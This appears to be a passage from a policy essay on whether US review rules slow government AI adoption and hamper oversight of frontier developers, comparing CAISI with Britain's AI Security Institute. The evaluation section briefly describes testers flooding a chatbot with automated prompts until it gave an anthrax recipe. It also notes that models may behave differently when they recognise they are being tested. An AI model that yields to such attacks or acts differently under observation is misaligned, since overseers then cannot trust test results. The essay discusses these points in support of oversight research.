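If review were the main reason government has been slow to adopt AI, organisations that face less review should be well ahead. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses about AI. In September 2023, fewer than 4 per cent had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by autumn 2025 about 10 per cent had. When the Bureau changed the question to ask about any business function, the figure rose to roughly 17 per cent. Most of the firms that did not use AI thought it didn't suit their business, a reason unrelated to OMB's rules.

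These figures do not show that government is ahead of business. Nearly every large agency could answer yes to the Bureau's question, but so could nearly every large company. The headline figure counts each firm once, and most American firms are tiny. *AI Adoption in America* (2024), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, reports that fewer than 6 per cent of firms in a Census survey used AI in 2017, but just over 18 per cent did when firms were weighted by number of employees. A fair test would compare the share of claims handled with AI at a benefits agency and at an insurer of similar size doing similar work. Neither the federal inventory nor the Census survey provides that figure.

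Canada has had mandatory AI reviews for longer than the United States. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. It covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit, but not tools that only draft text. Before launch, the department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, the scored questionnaire that Friedler and Selbst describe. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. The duties are light at the lowest level. From the second level up, the department needs a peer review, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

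Review requirements don't seem to have stopped Canadian departments from using AI. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with about 400 entries from 42 institutions. But when Joanna Redden of Western University released a list of 303 automated and AI tools in Canadian government in spring 2024, departments had published only 18 of the assessments the directive requires. Many of the 303 tools didn't need one because they weren't used to make decisions or were too old for the directive to cover. Even so, publishing only 18 in about four years suggests that some departments were skipping required assessments, so Canada is a poor test of how strict review affects adoption.

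Britain requires less. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, a public body publishes a record describing a tool and its purpose, data and risks. Nobody has to approve the record before the tool goes into use, and the standard requires no independent review. The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the public website had only 33 records as of January.

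The lighter rule did not produce rapid adoption. In autumn 2023, while the standard was still voluntary, the National Audit Office surveyed British public bodies and found that 32 of the 87 respondents had deployed AI, usually one or two tools. About 70 per cent named a shortage of skills as a barrier. The Public Accounts Committee later pointed to old technology, which made up an estimated 28 per cent of central government systems, and to difficulty filling digital and data jobs, half of which went unfilled when advertised in 2024.

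These are much the same complaints that American agencies make, but they come from a country without an equivalent of OMB's practices, so they are reasonable evidence that a government can be slow for reasons other than review requirements. They don't show that review causes no delay, because British bodies must also assess data protection risks before many uses of personal data, and nobody knows how fast Britain would have moved under Canada's rules. Neither country publishes how long it takes to get from proposing a tool to using it.

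### How to isolate the effect of review

To isolate the effect of review, a study would need the dates when each project began, entered and left each review, and first went into use, including projects that were abandoned. It would also need to compare projects that faced different levels of review for reasons outside the agency's control, because officials who choose lighter review may also be more skilled, less careful or under more pressure to launch.

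OMB could create that difference by lottery. Agencies would register proposed high-impact uses, and OMB would randomly assign half to a shared review team with a time limit and leave the rest in the usual process. All would still be tested. If projects normally took twelve months, with a standard deviation of eight, researchers would need about 112 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-month difference. The whole government lists only 445 high-impact uses, many of them already running, so the trial might take several years. It should also count the faults each process caught before launch and the wrongful decisions made afterwards, since a faster process that misses more faults could be worse overall.

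Without a lottery, researchers could study cases where agencies interpret the same rule differently. According to Brookings, ICE tended to mark a tool as not high-impact when its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked such tools as high-impact. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security and do some similar work. Outside experts could match tools from the two agencies without seeing their labels, then compare how long each took to deploy. However, ICE was expanding fast and may have hurried all its deployments regardless of label, which would weaken the comparison.

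The hiring memo allows a cleaner comparison because it did not cover tools for other uses, such as staff training. Suppose the average hiring project took twelve months before the memo and eight afterwards, while the average training project went from twelve to ten. Training projects probably got two months shorter because of better models or easier purchasing, which would have helped hiring projects too, so the memo itself would have shortened hiring projects by about two months. Researchers would have to check that the time taken by both kinds of project had followed similar trends before August, and get the starting dates from agencies' project files.

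## What limits the government bodies that test frontier models?

If review requirements weaken oversight of frontier developers, the damage should be visible at CAISI, the federal office with the most experience testing their models. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is short of money and has no permanent director, but OMB's AI safeguards have almost nothing to do with either problem.

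### What a tester needs

Government testers need access to a frontier model before its release, because nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The model isn't on sale at that point, so they need either the developer's consent or a law that compels access. This makes a frontier model harder to test than a car, because the US road safety regulator can buy one from a dealer, crash it into a wall, publish the result and set standards that manufacturers must meet.

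Testers must understand both machine learning and the danger they are testing for, since somebody who knows no chemistry can't tell whether a model's recipe would work. They also need a lot of computing power, because a single attempt reveals little. Suppose a model can break into a test network one time in ten. Testers who let it try five times have a 59 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed, and thirty attempts reduce that to 4 per cent. Testers also need secure facilities, because a correct answer to a dangerous question is itself dangerous and some facts about real attacks are classified.

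A government can't act on a bad test result unless it has legal authority to delay or restrict the model. Its testers also need to be free to report what they find, or Congress and the public can't tell whether the developer fixed the problem.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

The details vary, but an evaluation usually goes roughly like this:

1. The testers and the developer agree on which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and who may see the results.
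2. The testers choose a danger and decide what result would be worrying. In chemistry, they might ask how much further a novice gets with the model than without it, which evaluators call "uplift".
3. They write or choose tests that the model can't have seen in training.
4. They measure what the model can do, preferably with its safeguards off. A model that refuses every question reveals nothing about what it would know if somebody got past the refusals.
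5. They attack the safeguards on the version that the developer plans to release.
6. They report the weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them, and then they test again.
7. The developer decides whether to release the model.

CAISI can often do the fourth step properly. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

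The third step is slow. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts chose its 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. A test that long can measure a model's accuracy to within about four percentage points, whereas a 60-question test could be off by thirteen. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models often answered questions even when they had identified a possible harmful use.

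Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISSI's closest counterpart, let reporters watch the fifth step. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it supplied a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

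A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem the institute is studying. Good behaviour in step five would then be weak evidence of how the model will behave after release, and more computing power alone would not solve this.

### Do OMB's safeguards apply to model testers?

Neither of OMB's memoranda plainly exempts an agency that tests a company's model by agreement. Their lists of exclusions are almost identical, and the testing is exempt only if it fits one of those exclusions.

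A test under a voluntary agreement doesn't obviously fall under the exclusion for assessing a provider that is the "target or potential target" of an enforcement or national security action. The argument that it does became stronger in June 2026. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models that month, so any frontier developer might now be the next target.

The exclusion for developing general test methods would cover writing DualChem, but perhaps not using it to test whether one company's model is dangerous. The exclusion for research fits that testing better, because finding out what a model can do is research, and CAISSI isn't doing it to develop a tool for an agency to use.

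Classified testing is more clearly exempt, since M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. Vought also exempts intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks. His definition of an agency leaves out contractor-run laboratories that do national defence research.

Even if none of these exclusions held, the minimum practices would rarely apply to model testing, because they cover only high-impact AI. OMB explained in M-24-10 that it was concerned with risks from "reliance on AI outputs". Testers who check whether a chatbot will provide an anthrax recipe don't rely on its answer to make decisions about anyone's benefits or liberty.

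The minimum practices therefore apply to CAISI if it uses AI as any office might, for example to rank job applicants, but almost never when it tests a model. One borderline case is the use of one model to grade another's answers, which is common in evaluations. OMB presumes that AI used for export controls is high-impact, so if officials restricted a model mainly because of an AI grader's scores, the grader might need its own impact assessment and testing. A careful evaluator would check the grader against human experts anyway.

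### Which rules do bind them?

Older rules that cover every federal office affect testers more. CAISSI still needs an authority to operate for its computers, which may run models that attempt cyberattacks. Security officials normally try to keep such attacks off their networks. OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face showed that a strict check is justified.

Purchasing rules apply when CAISSI rents computing power or hires a contractor, but not when developers agree to give it access to unreleased models. DualChem didn't involve an ordinary purchase either, because CAISSI and Scale worked on it under a cooperative research agreement, in which the agency contributes staff and facilities but doesn't pay the company. They announced the partnership in February 2025 and released the test 20 months later. FedScoop doesn't break down that time, so it could reflect paperwork, staff shortages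 or the difficulty of writing 600 good chemistry questions.

The Paperwork Reduction Act could delay a study in which volunteers fill in the same questionnaire after using a model, but a government body needs no clearance to prompt the model itself.

Hiring is probably a tighter limit. The main federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, while experienced researchers can earn millions at a frontier developer. Staff who work on classified tests also need security clearances, which can take months.

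Britain has loosened its pay rules for the AI Security Institute, but a senior evaluator there still earns roughly what the American scale allows. Tech Nation's job advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* offers up to £145,000 (about $195,000) at the top grade, made up of £68,770 in salary and £76,230 as a "technical talent allowance". The allowance lets the institute pay specialists about twice the normal salary for the grade. The institute's larger staff must therefore be due more to the number of posts it can fund, and perhaps to job security, than to higher top pay.

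People with the right skills have also often worked for or invested in the companies they would test. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. A government that refused to hire anyone with such ties would have few experienced candidates.

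### CAISSI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISSI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. The Commerce Department said Fall's appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started only at the end of June, then also became acting head of CAISSI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

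CAISSI receives $10 million a year from Congress. If each evaluator costs $250,000 in pay, benefits and office space, forty evaluators would use the whole amount, leaving nothing for computing. Transformer reports that CAISSI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a fund for modernising federal technology, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

CAISI has done a lot of testing with that money. NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The new agreements provide for tests before and after release and allow classified work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* adds that CAISI had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. So five of the leading developers were cooperating,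 but no law requires them to continue. Later in May the Commerce Department deleted a webpage about the new agreements without explanation.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order. Within weeks, Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He pointed out that CAISI's published work had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some findings would help attackers and should stay secret, at least until the developer has fixed the problem, but that is a much stronger reason to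 edit reports than to stop publishing them.

CAISSI's reports were still on hold in November. That month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both are possible, but outsiders can't check for interference while the reports stay secret.

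CAISSI's evaluations also seem to have had little influence on the government's decisions in June. Forlini reports that the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. CAISSI seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

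The federal government can therefore restrict a frontier model when it wants to, but it has no settled way of basing that decision on what its testers find. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) attributes the lack of trust in the administration's oversight to agency cuts, contradictory attitudes to regulation and the influence of outside interests. More evaluators would help with the first of these problems, but a president could still ignore their findings.

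### Classified testing under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which led to the pause in publication, gives the NSA the central role in cyber testing. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only listed as a body to consult.

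A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can refuse, because the scheme is voluntary and the order says that nothing in it authorises a licensing requirement.

Thirty days may be enough to test for known kinds of attack, but internal use can start before the testing does. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for about six weeks when the public learned of it. If partners received the model that same day, a 30-day window ending then would have opened almost two weeks after staff began using it. A model that was dangerous inside the company could have caused harm before the window opened.

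The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon but was bad at hacking would not meet the threshold. CAISI's voluntary agreements still allow tests for other dangers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear who will do much of the technical work.

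The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. This would take extra time, but the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for funding.

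Outsiders will probably never be able to use the NSA's new role to check the critics' argument that OMB's minimum practices held testers back. The NSA is exempt from those practices, so if the critics are right, its classified testing should go noticeably better than CAISI's did. But the NSA also has far more money and staff than CAISI, which could also explain better results, and the public can't see those results.

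### The British institute

The AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than CAISSI, but it has much more money. In its research spending plans, the British science and technology department, which runs the institute, allocated it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025).

At mid-2026 exchange rates, £60 million is about $81 million, or eight times CAISSI's appropriation. Transformer's ratio of almost six to one seems to compare the earlier £66 million with CAISSI's $15 million, which includes a loan. Britain's funding advantage is large by either ratio, though inflation will gradually reduce the value of a fixed £60 million.

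| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | £60 million a year from 2026–27 |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff |
| Head | Acting | Interim |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by spring 2026 |
| Access before release | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
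| Reports on models | Halted in June 2026 | Publishes some and keeps others private |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The testing figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISSI counts evaluations and DSIT's annual report counts models. Still, CAISSI appears to be active. The two bodies differ more clearly in what others can learn from their work. The British institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it, and security experts cited them widely. It has also published a report on trends in frontier AI and made its testing software, Inspect, freely available.

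Transformer reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none credited to CAISSI. This may mean that CAISSI found fewer, but developers choose what goes into a system card, and CAISSI may have found weaknesses that are classified.

The British government has also given its testers access to decision-makers. Leung advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

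The AI Security Institute's access to developers is less certain. Its website says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. The institute may see some safety methods but not the training data or process. It depends on developers to invite it, and most of the companies whose models it tests are American. If a developer stopped sharing its unreleased models, the institute could test only models that were already public.

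Britain never had OMB's minimum practices, so those practices can't explain why the British and American institutes differ. CAISI is small mainly because Congress gives it little money, and it stopped publishing because officials told it to.

### Private assessors inside the companies

Some of the closest outside scrutiny of developers now comes from private organisations. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

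OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

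These assessors may see what neither CAISSI nor the NSA would see in a 30-day test, such as how staff use a model before release. They can also publish their conclusions, which CAISSI currently can't do. But they generally won't have a government's classified knowledge of how real attackers work, and they can examine only what the developer allows.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have a legal right to be there, so the bank can't send them home, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

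## Does using AI make a government better at overseeing its makers?

Review requirements that keep many officials from using AI weaken oversight of developers only if those officials would have learned something from using it that overseers need to know, and if that knowledge would have reached the few people who do the overseeing. Both conditions depend heavily on how those officials would have used AI.

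### What each kind of use teaches

Staff learn little about testing models from using an office assistant, such as a chatbot that drafts emails, but the experience still has some value for oversight. An official who has watched a model finish a day's programming in an hour will probably take warnings about rapid progress more seriously than one who has only read about it.

Staff can learn more when their agency uses AI in its own decisions. Those who test a model that sorts disability appeals have to decide what counts as an error, find old cases with known outcomes and compare one version with the next. A good tester who moved from a benefits agency to evaluating frontier models would have to learn about cyberattacks but would already know how to design a fair test. If the vendor does the testing, its staff learn these skills instead.

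Inspectors who use AI in their inspections are already overseers, so the skill they gain doesn't have to be passed on to other staff. However, most of these tools search companies' accounts or choose which factories to visit, so staff learn about fraud or pollution rather than about AI. The closest match to overseeing a developer is using one model to attack or grade another, and OMB's safeguards barely apply to that work at CAISI.

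For the other two uses, it matters how closely the agencies that use AI are connected to those that oversee its developers. According to Brookings, federal AI use is concentrated in a handful of large agencies, and Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, does not regulate AI developers.

### Absorptive capacity

The best theoretical support for learning by use comes from research on companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students new to programming. Similarly, firms that do their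 own research make better use of research done elsewhere.

The theory also gives a reason to hurry. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing in its knowledge may never catch up. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". The firm can't recognise the signs that it should invest, and the longer it waits, the more the missing knowledge costs to acquire. If governments work the same way, an agency that starts a year late may end up more than a year behind.

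But the details of the theory are much less helpful to critics of review. Cohen and Levinthal say that brief exposure to a subject is not enough and that the intensity of effort is critical. They also expect products that require less expertise to spread faster, and give "user friendly" computers as an example. Chatbots are among the easiest software to use, so an agency can give one to 10,000 employees without gaining much technical knowledge.

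They also argue that absorptive capacity tends to develop as a by-product of ordinary work only when the new knowledge is close to that work. Otherwise, an organisation has to build it deliberately. Deciding pension claims has little in common with finding out whether a model can help make a chemical weapon. The theory therefore suggests that a government wanting to understand frontier models should pay people to study them.

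The theory supports one version of the critics' worry. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can quickly buy the capacity it lacks, because new specialists need competent colleagues and time to learn how the organisation works. A few researchers hired from a frontier developer might achieve little in a department where nobody else understands them. Even fairly basic technical knowledge in the rest of government would then help.

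The evidence is indirect, though. Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory by checking whether firms' research spending responded to how much there was to learn and how hard it was to learn. It did, but they didn't measure learning itself or study regulators.

### The informed buyer

A government that buys AI has a practical reason to understand it. Officials who can test rival products are harder to overcharge, and they ask some of the same questions as an overseer, such as whether the model does what the company says. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a report for the federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended keeping some technical staff even at agencies that buy their tools. It cited the Department of Homeland Security, which said it could not explain the failure rates of its iris scanners because the technology was proprietary.

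This argument works well for products on sale. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, brought at least eight AI-related cases in 2023 and 2024, including some against firms that had misled investors about their use of AI. Officials who have heard a few AI sales pitches might well be quicker to spot such exaggeration, but buying AI doesn't let them see the models a developer has yet to release.

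### Hammond's argument about volume

Hammond (2023), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI*, told the Office of Management and Budget that the risks of adopting AI must be balanced against the "greater risks" of adopting it too slowly. Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, was concerned mainly with workload. The Food and Drug Administration typically approves about 50 novel drugs a year. If AI helps companies discover 5,000 a year, the agency's reviewers will need AI to keep up. He also pointed to the roughly 30 lawyers who police competition in US health care for the Federal Trade Commission and have to read tens of thousands of an executive's emails by hand. He assumed private law firms were already using AI for the same task.

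His argument is persuasive for agencies that may face a flood of applications, but there are only a few frontier developers. If five of them each released a new model every four months, testers would have 15 to examine in a year. Testing each one thoroughly is hard, but the number alone wouldn't overwhelm a well-funded office.

Hammond's argument would apply much better if officials gained the right to inspect how developers use models internally. A company running thousands of AI agents would produce far more records than any staff could read, so inspectors would need AI to search them. Officials would have to gain access before adopting AI, because without access they would have no records to search.

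He also warned that AI could make inspection too strict. Most drivers roll through stop signs, and legislators wrote traffic laws expecting police to miss nearly all of these violations. If a regulator began using AI to catch every small violation, it would in effect make the law harsher without anyone voting for the change.

### Does AI make inspectors better?

Agencies were using machine learning to enforce the law well before chatbots. Engstrom and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the 142 federal agencies they studied had at least experimented with AI. At the SEC, one tool learned from past filings to predict which of more than 7,000 companies might be manipulating their reported earnings. Another searched more than six billion trading records for people who repeatedly traded on inside information. Staff reviewed the results of both tools before acting.

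Agencies have since added more tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a later report for the same body, describes the Environmental Protection Agency's experiments with software that chooses which sites to inspect. According to a 2025 GAO report on financial regulators, the Federal Reserve uses AI to search bank examination files, most of which contain from 100 to more than 1,000 documents. None of the regulators GAO asked were using generative AI to supervise firms or markets at the time.

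Few studies measure whether such tools change what companies do. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) examines an early warning system at Brazil's central bank, where one of the three economists works. The system flags possible problems in a bank's data, and supervisors then raise them with the bank. After being flagged, banks increased both the bad loans they reported and the money they set aside for losses by about 20 per cent relative to unflagged banks, which suggests that they had been understating their risks. The central bank didn't flag banks at random, but the result held when the economists matched flagged banks with similar unflagged ones.

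This is good evidence that technology can strengthen oversight, but the software did not replace supervisors' judgement, since the effect was larger when experienced supervisors handled the case. It was also larger for banks far from the supervisor's office. Degryse and colleagues think the flags changed banks' beliefs about what the central bank could find out. A frontier developer has less reason to change its beliefs, because US officials see its unreleased models only when it agrees to show them.

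### Where bank regulators get their expertise

Drug regulators don't manufacture drugs, car safety regulators don't build cars, and bank examiners don't lend money, yet they oversee the companies that do. This suggests that regulators don't need to use or make a product to oversee it.

According to GAO's report, bank regulators learned about AI by training their examiners, hiring people who already understood it, setting up working groups and exchanging information with foreign regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also asked academics for research papers and planned to have them present their findings to its staff.

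Financial regulators also learned about AI by supervising companies that use it. Between 2019 and 2023, the OCC reviewed how seven large banks used AI. It found that some had classed their AI models as low risk, which meant the banks might check those models less often, and that all seven gave limited information about their efforts to test for bias. In 2023, the SEC examined about 30 investment advisers, partly to improve its understanding of AI in the industry. The argument that governments learn to oversee AI by using it leaves out this way of learning, which requires a legal right to look inside the company.

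The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, makes a useful comparison with the OCC.

| | OCC | NCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Its own AI in supervision, as GAO describes it | Plans only | Stress tests; checks for errors in quarterly reports |
| Guidance on the risks of models | Covers all types | Covers only interest rate models |
| Power to examine outside suppliers | Yes | No |
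| AI-related findings since fiscal year 2020 | 17 matters requiring attention | One document of resolution and a letter to one credit union |

The regulator that was already using AI, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), was worse equipped to oversee it. The NCUA last updated its guidance on models in October 2016. Credit unions usually can't afford to build AI, so they buy it, but the NCUA can't examine the companies that supply it. The Government Accountability Office recommended in 2015 that Congress consider giving the NCUA that power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. An NCUA analyst who understands predictive models well may still have no right to examine the one that approves a credit union's loans.

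The number of findings is poor evidence about skill. The OCC supervises much larger institutions, which probably use more AI, and it may have had tools that GAO didn't describe, because it had not yet published its own AI inventory. The missing legal power is better evidence, because experience with AI would not supply it. Similarly, the US road safety regulator wanted crash data for simulated tests of automated cars, but Engstrom and colleagues thought it might lack the authority to make manufacturers hand the data over.

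### The FDA as a test of the link

Engstrom and colleagues make their most direct case for a link when they argue that in-house technical skill helps the FDA both use AI and regulate medical devices that contain it. By 2020 the agency had cleared software that detects strokes, bone fractures and an eye disease, generally after checking that the software did better than the existing standard, often a human professional.

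The agency had also tried AI on its own work. It received more than 1.8 million reports in 2017 about possible harm from drugs, and its analysts built models to find the serious ones. In a pilot on liver failure, the best model correctly identified 91 per cent of the serious cases and wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of the others. Officials still decided the results weren't accurate enough for routine use.

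That project presumably taught the analysts a lot about the limits of AI, but it concerned drugs, and a separate FDA centre oversees devices. Starting in 2017, an official at the device centre hired 13 engineers, including AI experts, to prepare the agency to regulate AI in health care. Engstrom and colleagues do not show that any staff or lessons from the drug project reached the device centre. On their account, the FDA gained the skill to regulate AI mainly by hiring people for that purpose.

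AI does differ from drugs and cars in a way that supports the critics, because a model can help reviewers assess another model by searching records, writing test questions and looking for weaknesses. A government that couldn't use good models for this work would be at a disadvantage against companies that can. This is a strong reason to give CAISSI and similar offices excellent tools quickly, but a much weaker reason to relax the safeguards on a model that decides pension claims.

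### Depending on the companies

Heavy use could also make oversight worse. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) lists growing reliance on AI as a risk to oversight, especially if agencies automate critical work and only a few companies can supply the models. Those companies could use their position to avoid scrutiny or influence policy. Vaintrob still mostly argues for faster adoption. She thinks that without better tools for checking compliance, regulators may not understand what AI companies are doing. She also fears that a government that delays will rush to adopt AI during a crisis, with less time for testing.

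Using AI could make a government worse at overseeing its makers. Officials would hesitate to suspend a developer's model if doing so would stop benefit payments. Staff may also lose the ability to do the work themselves, and Engstrom and colleagues warned that badly managed AI could "hollow out the human expertise inside agencies". Suppliers may have conflicts of interest. A contractor that built a classification tool for the US patent office advertised that experience to sell its services to patent applicants.

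There is little direct evidence yet about lock-in to AI suppliers. The best evidence that government struggles to replace old systems comes from ordinary software. In 2020 most of the Social Security Administration's supporting applications were still written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and its data was spread across about 200 databases. An agency that builds a model deeply into such systems may keep it for a long time, though a chatbot that drafts emails should be much easier to replace.

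In 2026, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude and later put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, even though agencies had been Anthropic's customers. This is some evidence against the idea that a government is lenient with its suppliers. However, agencies could turn to other developers, and officials might have been more cautious if they had depended on a single supplier. The end of OpenAI's $1 offer will be a better test of lock-in. If agencies keep paying a much higher price when a rival is cheaper and just as good, they probably can't easily switch.

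Testing can reduce this dependence. Suppose that changing suppliers would cost an agency $2 million, mostly to test the new model, retrain staff and repeat the security work. Its current supplier could charge almost $2 million more than an equally good rival over the contract, and the agency still wouldn't save money by switching. If having a good set of test cases cut the cost of switching to $500,000, the supplier could overcharge by only a quarter as much. A review requirement that makes the agency keep those tests may therefore strengthen its position against the developer.

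### Building and buying

Agencies learn more from AI they build themselves than from AI that contractors build for them. In the 2020 survey, agency staff had developed 53 per cent of the AI uses, more than researchers had expected. The Social Security Administration had hired lawyers with technical skills, who helped develop software that looks for errors in draft disability decisions. Because they understood both the law and the code, they could make the code fit the law, and their knowledge stayed in the agency.

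Engstrom and colleagues suggest that agencies buy, rather than build, things whose quality is easy to measure. They note that contracting out "makes more sense for police cars than for police officers". Building also doesn't guarantee advanced skills. They could clearly rate only 12 per cent of the AI uses they studied as highly sophisticated, though most agencies had published too little detail for them to judge.

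Building an AI tool in-house also gives an agency less knowledge and control of the model than it used to. An analyst who trained a fraud model in 2020 chose the data and the method, and could find out why the model made mistakes. Someone who now connects a commercial language model to an agency's files controls the instructions and the tests, but can't see how the developer trained the model.

Government staff can learn more from using open models than closed ones. In a letter to OMB, Stanford HAI (2023) recommended that agencies use open-source software by default, and argued that open research had helped people find vulnerabilities and biases in large models. Staff who run an open-weight model on their own computers can keep an old version, retrain it and see how its behaviour changes, which is much closer to an evaluator's work than using a chatbot is.

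Even then, only a small technical team learns the skill, and it helps oversight only if some of its members move to an office that oversees developers. Nobody seems to have counted how many do. Burns, Leung and Beaumont have all led government testing of models. Burns and Leung came from frontier developers. Beaumont came from GCHQ, which fits the critics' theory better, but OMB exempts GCHQ's American counterpart from the safeguards that critics blame.

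## Which reforms would cut the cost of review and keep the protection?

Some reforms would help a benefits agency start using AI sooner, and others would help CAISI examine frontier developers, but few would do both. Two tests help to sort them: whether a reform would have prevented a known failure of government automation, such as Michigan's MiDAS, Australia's Robodebt or the Dutch childcare model, and whether it would give evaluators of frontier models something they now lack, such as money, a legal right of access or freedom to publish.

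### Narrower triggers and review scaled to risk

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to apply the full safeguards to fewer uses. RegLab asked OMB to do that in 2023, and the government's personnel office did it for hiring in 2026. Canada takes a more gradual approach, in which duties rise with a system's score on a questionnaire. Caputo would scale documentation similarly, requiring a great deal for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits and very little for one that sorts incoming mail. These approaches respond to the critics' claims that government faces extra review and that review slows its use of AI.

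The savings in staff time could be large. Suppose a full review takes 110 staff days and a light one takes 20 (both figures are invented), and half of the 445 high-impact uses in the federal inventory need only the light one. The reviews would take about 29,000 staff days instead of 49,000. An hour of screening questions about each of the other 3,166 uses would add only about 400 days.

The main risk is that an office in a hurry will give its own project a low score, much as agencies have relabelled high-impact uses. Inspectors general could discourage this by checking a random sample of the low scores.

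A narrower trigger would not have prevented MiDAS or Robodebt, which OMB's definition of AI would probably have missed. Basing the trigger on what a decision does to people, whatever software produces it, would make more sense. Canada's directive does this and covers rule-based systems. An American version could drop the review of many harmless AI tools and start reviewing formulas that create debts, but it would not help evaluators of frontier models.

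### Assessing a product once

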